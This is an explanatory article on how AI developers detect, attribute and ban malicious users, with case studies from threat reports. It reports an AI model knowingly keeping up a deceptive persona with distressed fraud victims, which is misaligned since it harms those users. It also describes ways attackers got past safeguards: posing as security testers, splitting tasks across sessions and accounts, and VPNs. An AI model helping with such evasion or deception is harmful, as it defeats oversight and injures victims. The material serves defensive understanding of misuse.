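# Banning Malicious Users of AI Models: What Account Takedowns Stop and What They Leave Behind

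## What it means to ban a user of an AI model

When an AI developer bans an account, it withdraws a user's or an organisation's access to its models. Developers ban people who break their rules. The cases that attract the most attention involve threat actors, the security industry's term for people or groups that carry out malicious activity. They include spies, propagandists, fraudsters and, occasionally, people trying to build a weapon. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all publish reports on such cases.

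Threat intelligence is the work of identifying threat actors, their methods and their infrastructure, and sharing the findings. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short page on how the company's investigators do this work, lists the ban as the fourth of six steps. Investigators first detect the misuse, look into it and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind it. After the ban, they improve the company's safeguards and share what they learned. Anthropic says the ban is meant to "cut off access to Claude", which is a narrower aim than stopping the operation. Once misuse has happened, how much a ban can limit the harm depends largely on whether the banned user already has everything he needs and whether he can carry on with another model.

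### How people reach a model

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are hosted models, which means that the model, a very large file of numbers called parameters, stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. When a user types a request, it goes to those servers with some proof of who is asking. The servers check the proof, run the model and send back an answer. The developer can ban a user because every request has to pass this check. Once the developer marks the account as closed, the next request returns an error.

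The proof can be the login of a chat account, which is how most individuals use these systems. A company or university is more likely to have an organisation account, which covers many people under one contract and one bill. Programmers use an API key, a secret string that lets a program call the model, with the calls billed to the key's owner. The program can send requests all night without anyone at a keyboard. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to all of these users, to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to people who use another firm's product with Claude built in.

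Bans become less precise as more companies stand between the user and the developer. A reseller sells access through its own accounts, so a developer that can see only the reseller's account may have to cut off all of the reseller's customers or none. Cloud platforms also complicate bans. In its terms for customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, Anthropic (2024) described an environment that Google hosts and manages, and made each customer responsible for securing its own Google Cloud account. Customers log in through Google, so shutting one out presumably takes some cooperation between the two companies.

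Even a direct API key identifies an account, not a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, who stole AI API keys during break-ins. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Revoking a stolen key shuts out the thief, but it also interrupts the paying customer's access until they get a new key, and it doesn't affect any account the thief holds in his own name.

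None of this works with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer receives no requests from these copies, so it has no login to check or key to revoke. It can take the file off its website, but existing copies keep working. This also makes open-weight models an obvious substitute for someone who has lost access to a hosted one.

### Future requests and answers already delivered

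Banning a user blocks future requests to the model but does not delete answers the user has already saved. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot on Monday for a convincing fake message from a bank and pastes the answer into a document. The developer closes his account on Tuesday, so when he asks for the same message in Portuguese on Wednesday, he gets an error. He still has Monday's message on his laptop and can send it to ten thousand people.

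Real cases have the same structure, usually with more copies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of one cluster posed as Americans and generated short comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these on X through accounts that were probably fake. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, so the operators could no longer use them to generate comments, but it could not delete the posts already on X.

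When the model does part of the work itself, a ban stops only the steps that are still ahead and still need the model. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a group that misused AI and whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). The group set up AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, to check whether security products had started to detect its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. Each round requires new requests to a model, so a ban ends the rewriting. But the last working version of the malware is already on the attackers' servers and will run until defenders catch it.

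### The rules that bans enforce

Developers set out the grounds for a ban in a usage policy, which governs what people may do with the model, and a list of supported countries, which governs who may use it.

Anthropic's policy forbids, among many other things, breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, designing weapons, using fake personas to mislead people about who is speaking, and tracking people without their consent. Under the policy, a suspected violation is enough for Anthropic to warn the user, throttle, limit or suspend the user's access, or terminate it. A ban is the most severe of these measures. It differs from the much more common case in which an automated safeguard blocks a single answer, which Anthropic says does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule.

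Much of the policy depends on context. It lets a security researcher use Claude to look for vulnerabilities in a system she owns or has permission to test, but an attacker may send nearly the same request about someone else's system. Investigators have to tell the two apart, which is harder than writing the rule. Anthropic also reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that adjust the restrictions to their public mission and legal authority.

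The country rules are cruder. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, so a user there breaks the rules by logging in, whatever he goes on to ask. The operators in both clusters described above got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location by routing the connection through another place. Anthropic also considers ownership. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026), Claude is off limits to people in unsupported regions and to certain entities that are headquartered or incorporated there, or whose majority owners or controllers are there. A company that works for a government in such a region may therefore still be barred if it opens a branch abroad.

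Anthropic's rules also prohibit a banned user from opening a new account or using someone else's, and prohibit other users from providing access to a person or entity that Anthropic has banned. The ban therefore formally applies to the person or organisation. In practice, the developer can only disable an account or a key, so it has to recognise the same person when he returns under another name.

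Usage rules change as new cases of misuse appear. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and effective from 12 November, draws on misuse that the company's investigators had seen over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The earlier policy already prohibited this, but the relevant rules were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic has now combined them into one section on deceptive campaigns. It describes most of the changes as clarifications. They probably add few new grounds for a ban and mainly make the existing ones easier to cite.

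### Public reporting since 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for small jobs, such as looking up public information, translating, and finding errors in code. OpenAI dates the start of its public threat reporting to that month, and by October 2025 it had reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*).

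Reports came out more often in 2026, and several dealt with a single operation or country. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published on 25 February, is a collection of cases like the earlier reports, and it adds that a threat actor may use different AI models at different points in its work. The report on the two Chinese clusters followed in June. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, published on 6 August, describes bans on scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, where OpenAI also blocked new registrations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

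At least three more publications followed in the last quarter of the year, two from OpenAI and one from Google. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, of 8 October, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. The Russian one ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian one used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles under the names of invented journalists, and real news outlets published nearly 100 of them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned. It did give figures in a note of 20 November about campaigns to copy its models. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the company acts every week against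 thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that take part in these campaigns.

Anthropic has published less often and at greater length. It released reports in March, August and November 2025, then a long one in September 2026 covering activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The November 2025 report described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude to carry out attacks largely autonomously.

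Google's Threat Intelligence Group has published its series on misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools since January 2025. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had editions on 8 September and 16 November, the second subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, the November edition reported a trade in unauthorised access to models. It also reported that attackers use AI to compare software before and after a security update, find the flaw it fixed, and attack machines whose owners have not yet installed the update.

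In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues found that threat actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI had directly carried out or coordinated the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the results. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, since the two companies see different users and Anthropic says it picks its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. If the shift is real, though, a ban now disrupts more, because an operation that relies on the model to do its work loses more when access ends than one that used it to polish emails.

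### The kinds of misuse

Anthropic sorts the cases in its September 2026 report into seven areas of harm. These areas differ a good deal in how much the user needs from the model after the first few answers, and so in how much a ban can hinder the user.

- Cyber operations are break-ins to computer systems, for espionage or for money; GTG-20006 alone targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.
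- Influence operations are covert or deceptive efforts to shape public opinion, usually with the sponsor hidden, and The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* mentions four accounts that Anthropic blocked because staff and contractors of Russian state media used them to prepare material for RIA Novosti, Sputnik and RT.
- Surveillance covers the use of a model to build or run systems that watch people, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.
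- Scams and fraud range from a network of fake dating apps, in Anthropic's report, to the romance fraud, false investments and bogus police calls of the Poipet group.
- Biological misuse means seeking help with dangerous biological agents, for example to make one deadlier, more contagious or harder to detect.
- Conventional weapons development includes work on the software that steers and controls weapons, for which users have repeatedly tried to enlist Claude.
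- Illicit distillation is the unauthorised mass collection of one model's answers in order to train another, and one such case was the only one in the report to involve Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, Anthropic's most capable.

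## How developers find misuse and decide to ban

Services like Claude carry far more conversations than any team could read, so developers start with a signal, meaning anything that marks an account for closer inspection. Anthropic gets its signals from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources such as news reports. The investigation, attribution and ban that follow do not always come in that order. Anthropic has banned people it could not identify, and it has kept mapping networks after banning the accounts it already knew about.

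### The first signal

Some signals come from classifiers, automated systems that flag or block certain kinds of requests or answers. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, in ways that would affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange on the subject, but investigators kept going because the applicants appeared to be civilians and yet planned to do the work at a military research institute. They traced the request to a platform that disguised where its traffic came from and served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

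An account's behaviour can also reveal misuse, even when each message looks innocent. Warning signs include a random email address created just before first use and a login through a proxy (a server that relays a connection and hides where it started) that banned accounts have used before. Anthropic found an account with both signs that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A reseller was using it to relay messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

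Anthropic found GTG-04001 through a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a group of researchers who investigate the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The operator, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran a daily content operation through a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. He supplied the talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that favoured Russia and attacked France. He also asked for text without the usual marks of AI writing. Most of the output looked like the work of a local journalist. A reviewer who saw only the prompts could have noticed the slant, but probably couldn't have told who was behind the station. The researchers had already reported that Wagner created and funded it in 2017.

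Their work prompted Anthropic's internal review, and they independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, an influence branch of Wagner that it believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took over in late 2023. It removed the account and the organisation behind it, but by then the station had been broadcasting the material daily. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

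Companies also share leads with each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a user who mass-produced political tweets in Kenya. Investigators can also check their findings against published journalism. In June 2026 Anthropic banned a user who was building a tool to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It concluded that the user was working for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. Its findings independently supported a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, which had found a brochure for a very similar S2T product in leaked Colombian military files.

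### From one account to a network

Once investigators find a suspicious account, they look for others run by the same operator, because banning one achieves little if the operator has ten more. One method is to compare the servers, IP addresses and other infrastructure that the accounts use to connect.

GTG-14022, a China-based operation, used Claude as an automated system for "public opinion monitoring", the Chinese party-state's term for tracking and managing what people say online. The system took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them by political sensitivity and turned them into briefings for officials on dissidents, ethnic minorities and foreign media. Anthropic found a second group of accounts that shared infrastructure with the ones it was already investigating. It concluded with high confidence that the same actor ran both groups, banned them, and continued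 mapping a wider set of accounts tied to the same infrastructure.

Shared infrastructure alone doesn't prove that accounts are related, because a commercial VPN sends many unrelated customers' traffic through the same server. Anthropic noticed a shared VPN exit in two of three cases that it linked to Chinese police and state security work, but those users also had the same kind of targets and did the same kind of reporting for their superiors. Without those similarities, the shared exit would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

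Linking can also lead to bans on accounts that were never misused. Investigators connected nine accounts to GTG-27005, a small team of probable freelancers in Russia who were using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in its weapons development cases it banned every account it could link to the actor, so presumably all nine were closed. This is defensible, because the team could have carried on from any account left open. But the link has to be right, since a mistaken one would mean someone lost an account when nothing in it gave grounds for a ban.

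### Attribution and stated confidence

Attribution is the attempt to name the person, company or government behind the accounts. Anthropic often attaches low, medium or high confidence to its conclusions, and it can be surer of one claim about a case than of another. With GTG-14022, it had high confidence that the two clusters belonged together but only medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor rather than a government body. With GTG-14010, an operation that tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria, it had low confidence that the actor was a contractor rather than a government body. Anthropic does not give percentages for these levels, so outsiders cannot easily check how often its high-confidence judgements prove correct.

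Some users make attribution easy by telling the model who they are. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Investigators checked these disclosures against public sources. In another case, a user mentioned that he was an information security officer for the Chinese state.

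A developer can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. Anthropic could not tie GTG-17001, a user in China who was drafting the specification for an anti-torpedo weapon, to any specific entity. It still banned the account because the user was in an unsupported country and was designing a weapon, either of which was enough. Attribution matters more for deciding whether to ban a whole organisation and whom to warn. The exception is traffic that arrives through resellers. When companies use resellers' accounts to copy Claude's abilities, Anthropic tries to work out which company is responsible before it acts, because banning the accounts one at a time does little to stop the campaign.

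### What hides misuse

Openly malicious requests are easier to catch than disguised ones. An Iranian user whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006 was building malware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his plainly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when he broke the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. He also used free accounts in 16 separate organisations, each with a single user.

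GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen that worked on guided rockets and missiles, divided its work in much the same way, so that no single session revealed what the software was for. Each request may be acceptable on its own, so a classifier that looks at one request at a time is poorly suited to detecting this kind of misuse, and someone has to review the requests together.

In other cases, the requests are ordinary to begin with, so the user doesn't need to split them up to hide their purpose. GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, wanted German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew, among other things. He asked Claude to find suppliers in China and Hong Kong and to write emails requesting quotes, which presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research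 organisation. Purchasing departments routinely send emails like these, and Anthropic concedes that each of his requests looked "individually mundane".

This user stood out because he also had Claude write briefings for his director, which described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. If he had written them himself, Anthropic might have had little evidence except his location, which he hid with a VPN. A thief using a stolen API key is even harder to detect, because the thief's requests are mixed in with the paying customer's.

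### Keeping data and protecting privacy

Investigators can compare requests only if the developer has kept them. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide what its users were asking. A classifier can in principle still judge each request as it passes through, but investigators cannot read the requests afterwards or compare them from one week to the next.

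Anthropic still learned a lot about that platform, apparently because the platform's developers did their own programming through other accounts that the arrangement did not cover. In those sessions they discussed academic researchers as customers who disliked having requests blocked, and they built a mechanism to send a competitor's model any request Claude would refuse. Much of this would have stayed hidden if the developers had been as careful with their own accounts as they were with the service.

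Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biology assistance safely will require evidence of who users are and stored data that gives basic visibility into what they do. The cases support this fairly well. Investigators identified the Iranian propagandists from what they had said in earlier conversations, and could use the Moscow buyer's briefings as evidence only because Anthropic could read them.

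But there are serious reasons to keep less data. A hospital or law firm may have a duty to keep what it types confidential. Stored conversations can leak, and staff can read them. Anthropic notes in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that law enforcement agencies and governments may request conversations as well as other records. That possibility matters a great deal to dissidents, who are among the people several of the banned users were trying to track.

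Some of Anthropic's findings show how sensitive the material can be. Chinese AI companies had been passing their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found live passwords, internal company documents and data from hundreds of surveillance cameras. The investigators used this to expose the practice, but anyone who broke into the same records could do a great deal of harm with them.

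A developer could compromise by storing only the conversations that a classifier flags. This would protect most users' privacy, but it would be weakest against people who split their work into pieces, because the classifier may not flag any single piece. The developer could also require retention only for its riskiest capabilities. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this narrower form, since the chikungunya case is a good reason to keep records of advanced virology but a much weaker reason to keep everyone's letters and homework.

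### Banning at once or watching longer

Once investigators confirm that an account is malicious, they have to decide whether to close it immediately. A quick ban stops that account, but it also alerts the operator, who may move his other accounts before anyone connects them to him. Waiting gives investigators time to map the network and identify victims who need a warning, but it also means the developer knowingly lets the operation keep using its model.

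The harm from delaying a ban depends on what the user can still do. Investigating the chikungunya request before banning anyone carried relatively little risk, because the classifier was blocking the dangerous part. Waiting during a break-in would be much riskier. Anthropic reports that one group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token (a credential that lets software log in) to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A week of observation would probably not reveal enough to justify that harm. A developer might reasonably slow or limit the account while it investigates, which Anthropic's policy allows, although a user who notices the change may realize they are being investigated.

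Waiting until the end of an investigation to ban accounts does not guarantee that the operator will stay away either. Anthropic did this with all the accounts it had associated with the chikungunya platform, and the operator was back within days.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, while it was still investigating. Its report on the case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives a clearer timeline than most.

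Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The operators had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The operators had built a program that used Claude as one component. A person entered a target, and the program broke the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. It gave these jobs to several instances of Claude, which did them with standard open-source security tools. The program then collected the results and chose the next jobs. To get past Claude's training, the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate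 on its own, and the instance doing it did not have the wider context.

Human operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as approving the move from looking around a network to breaking into it, or choosing which data to take. In one type of job that Anthropic describes, Claude spent two to six hours logging into a database, extracting accounts and sorting the contents by intelligence value, and a human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the outcome. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity.

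Investigators confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. It made the case public on 13 November. In a commentary on a congressional hearing that discussed the case, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, said Anthropic had detected the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. If that is right, the last accounts banned could have been active for up to 24 days. There is also evidence that the group had by then handed its access to some victims' systems to other teams, who may not have needed Claude to use it.

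#### The critics and the reply

Outside researchers were unhappy with the report, mainly because it contained no indicators, the technical traces that let others recognise the same operation. Without indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, suggested that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer's requests for technical information went unanswered.

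Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded to the complaint in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements to exchange such information. This answers part of the complaint, but it doesn't help possible victims outside those agreements. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report lists domains, IP addresses and other traces for a number of cases.

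Critics also questioned how much the model had done. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, a security company, asked why attackers should get what they want from a model 90 per cent of the time when everyone else has to put up with flattery and refusals. His question confuses the model's share of the work, which Anthropic's figure measures, with how often the model complied or succeeded. Anthropic also reported that the model invented results, which suggests that the attackers had many of the usual problems.

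The 80 to 90 per cent figure covers only tactical work done once the framework existed, so it leaves out a large piece of skilled human labour. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. He also described the operation as not fully automatic, and estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated or how reliable its output had been. Her objection seems the hardest to answer from what Anthropic has published.

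Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. A spy agency may be content with a handful of successes out of 30 if most attempts take only a few minutes of an operator's attention. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether a human team would have done better against the same targets.

The attribution to China relies on similar evidence. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of roughly nine to six with weekends off. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that such a group would choose a closely watched American model when it could use a private one, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Anthropic's September 2026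 report makes the choice seem less strange. It describes several more operations that Anthropic ties to the Chinese state and that also went to some trouble to use Claude, perhaps because the operators thought it was the better tool.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack techniques, now lists GTG-1002 as an espionage actor with a "likely China nexus". The entry relies heavily on Anthropic's report, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

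### Why the date of the ban matters

Time to ban is the time between a user's first misuse of a model and their loss of access. It matters because the user has already received everything the model produced during that time. Anthropic rarely gives both dates, but the cases contain enough detail to show how much a user can get from a model in a few weeks.

A China-based app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real people, or nearly 170,000 messages a day. The real people had to pay to keep talking once they used up their quota. This kind of fraud constantly needs new replies, so a ban one day earlier prevents roughly one more day of fraud.

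With data theft, a late ban leaves the attacker holding the stolen records. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist used stolen API keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. He gained internal access to at least 14 of his 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions. He also used stolen material to build a database, published on the dark web, where visitors could look up people associated with the political movement he opposed. A ban in the first week might have spared some of the later victims, but by the end of the month it could no longer protect the people whose records he had.

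Propaganda is often timed to an event such as an election, so a ban can come too late to stop it. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles for Russian state media, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If so, the ban came at least two months after the election.

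The same dates suggest a long delay for GTG-54002, a network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025 the sites revealed their coordination by publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The ban would have followed in December at the earliest. The network published at least 8,913 articles, though few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption, which fits the network's small audience better than its large output.

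Anthropic acted sooner against the S2T surveillance tool, banning the account in June 2026 while the project was still a pilot. It found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. The user had already prepared more than 255 fake social media identities, which Anthropic thinks he meant to use later.

Sometimes a user finishes a project before any realistic ban could take effect, so a ban can affect only later projects. In about an hour, one customer of the relay account with more than a dozen users had Claude draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

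### Mistaken bans

Acting faster on weaker evidence would presumably mean banning more innocent people. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals that give some idea of the scale. The figures for early 2026 come from the July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and those for late 2025 come from the January version. The percentages are calculated from these totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
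|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, while reversals rose about 25-fold. About 3.5 per cent of bans led to an appeal in both periods, so reversals grew faster because a larger share of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have been banning more carelessly or reviewing appeals more generously, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

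These totals also do not yield an error rate. Some wrongly banned people never appeal, so 42,000 probably understates the number of mistakes. But a fraudster with a hundred throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal any of the bans, so the successful tenth of appeals is weak evidence about the bans that nobody contested. The totals also combine every ground for a ban, from breaching the usage policy to logging in from an unsupported country, so they cannot be used to work out how often the investigators who pursue spies and propagandists make mistakes.

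When an account shows signs of resale or use in an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they don't. Someone who uses a VPN for privacy and doesn't want to hand over an identity document could therefore lose access without having misused anything.

The hardest judgements concern dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. Botulinum toxin, for example, is extremely lethal and several countries pursued it as a weapon, but doctors use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms. In May 2026 Anthropic banned two researchers who were using Claude to study toxins. One had built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. The other was redesigning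 toxins by computer for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the identity of some of them vague in progress reports.

Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design. It is meant to stop novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, and these researchers were specialists working on new compounds. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and it withheld their names because naming them could endanger them. It banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions.

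Location was a convenient ground for the ban because Anthropic could establish where the researchers were without proving their intent. But the rule applies whatever the research is, so a colleague studying crop yields in the same unsupported country would also have broken it, while a scientist with the same project in a supported country would not have. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

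Judging users by intent would be fairer, but intent is hard to infer from conversations. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in that position would ask sincere questions, and investigators who read every word could still misjudge the work's purpose. Anthropic would prefer to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked beforehand. Some users would then be refused access instead of being banned later, but the developer would still have to decide which institutions to trust.

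## What a ban stops

Once a developer has closed the right accounts, the damage to an operation depends on what it still needs the model for. Some operators run a service that calls the model every time a customer types something. Others need it to revise their tools whenever defenders learn to counter them, or use it to take on more work than they could manage alone. A ban interrupts all of these uses, starting with the next request.

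### Services that need a new answer every time

The studio behind the fake dating apps, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, relied on Claude for most of its conversations. It advertised the apps to users in the United States as fully human, but Claude played roughly three in four of the profiles a user saw. Anthropic counted 2.36 million messages over two weeks, an average of about 36 a day from each AI persona and about 94 in total for each real person.

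The apps worked much like any chat service that uses a model. When a user wrote to a match, the studio's server sent the conversation to Claude with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer attaches to its requests. In it, the studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move the conversation through a fixed series of stages. The app then showed Claude's answer as the match's reply.

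The studio recruited gig workers by invitation to do what Claude couldn't. It paid them per message, video call and social media follow, so a suspicious user could sometimes see a live face. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies at a time for the workers to tap, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures. The studio's own software faked likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

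Anthropic could not count on Claude to refuse. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude almost always answered in character. In a few, including some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona.

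A ban can work where refusals failed, because every reply requires a new request to Claude. Once the studio loses access, Claude can no longer reply when a user writes to a match. The studio still has its apps, customer list and software that generates fake likes. Its gig workers can also keep chatting, but they would struggle to replace Claude's output. If each worker wrote one message a minute for eight hours, the studio would need about 350 of them every day to match it.

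That assumes the ban covers all of the studio's accounts. The studio got access through Chinese resellers and rotated between accounts, so closing one would probably have stopped the personas only until the server switched to the next. Anthropic banned many throwaway organisations, along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly, but does not report whether the apps' personas stopped working afterwards.

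A ban can also interrupt a break-in that AI agents are carrying out. After breaching a software company, one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used agents to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The agents did nearly all of the work, so a ban halfway through might have spared some of those companies, though the attacker would have kept the tokens already copied.

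### Malware that queries a model

A ban ordinarily can't affect malware that has already reached its victims, because malware normally carries its instructions with it or collects them from a server that the attacker controls. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described malware that instead sends requests to an AI model while it runs on a victim's computer. Each request needs a key or token, and the attacker may build the same one into every copy. If the provider disables that key or token, every copy that uses it fails at its next request, including copies on computers the provider doesn't know about.

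The clearest example is PROMPTSTEAL, malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine in 2025. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. In the background, it sends requests in plain English to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. One request is for Windows commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the victim's main folders into one place. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it gets back without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

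The program gets its commands from Qwen, so without an answer it has nothing to run. If Hugging Face disabled the tokens, which Google thinks were probably stolen, copies already on Ukrainian computers should stop collecting files. The attackers would still have everything those copies had sent. They could build a new version with another token, but they would also have to get it onto the victims' computers. OffSeq's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a summary of security research, calls this kind of malware potentially brittle because it relies on outside services.

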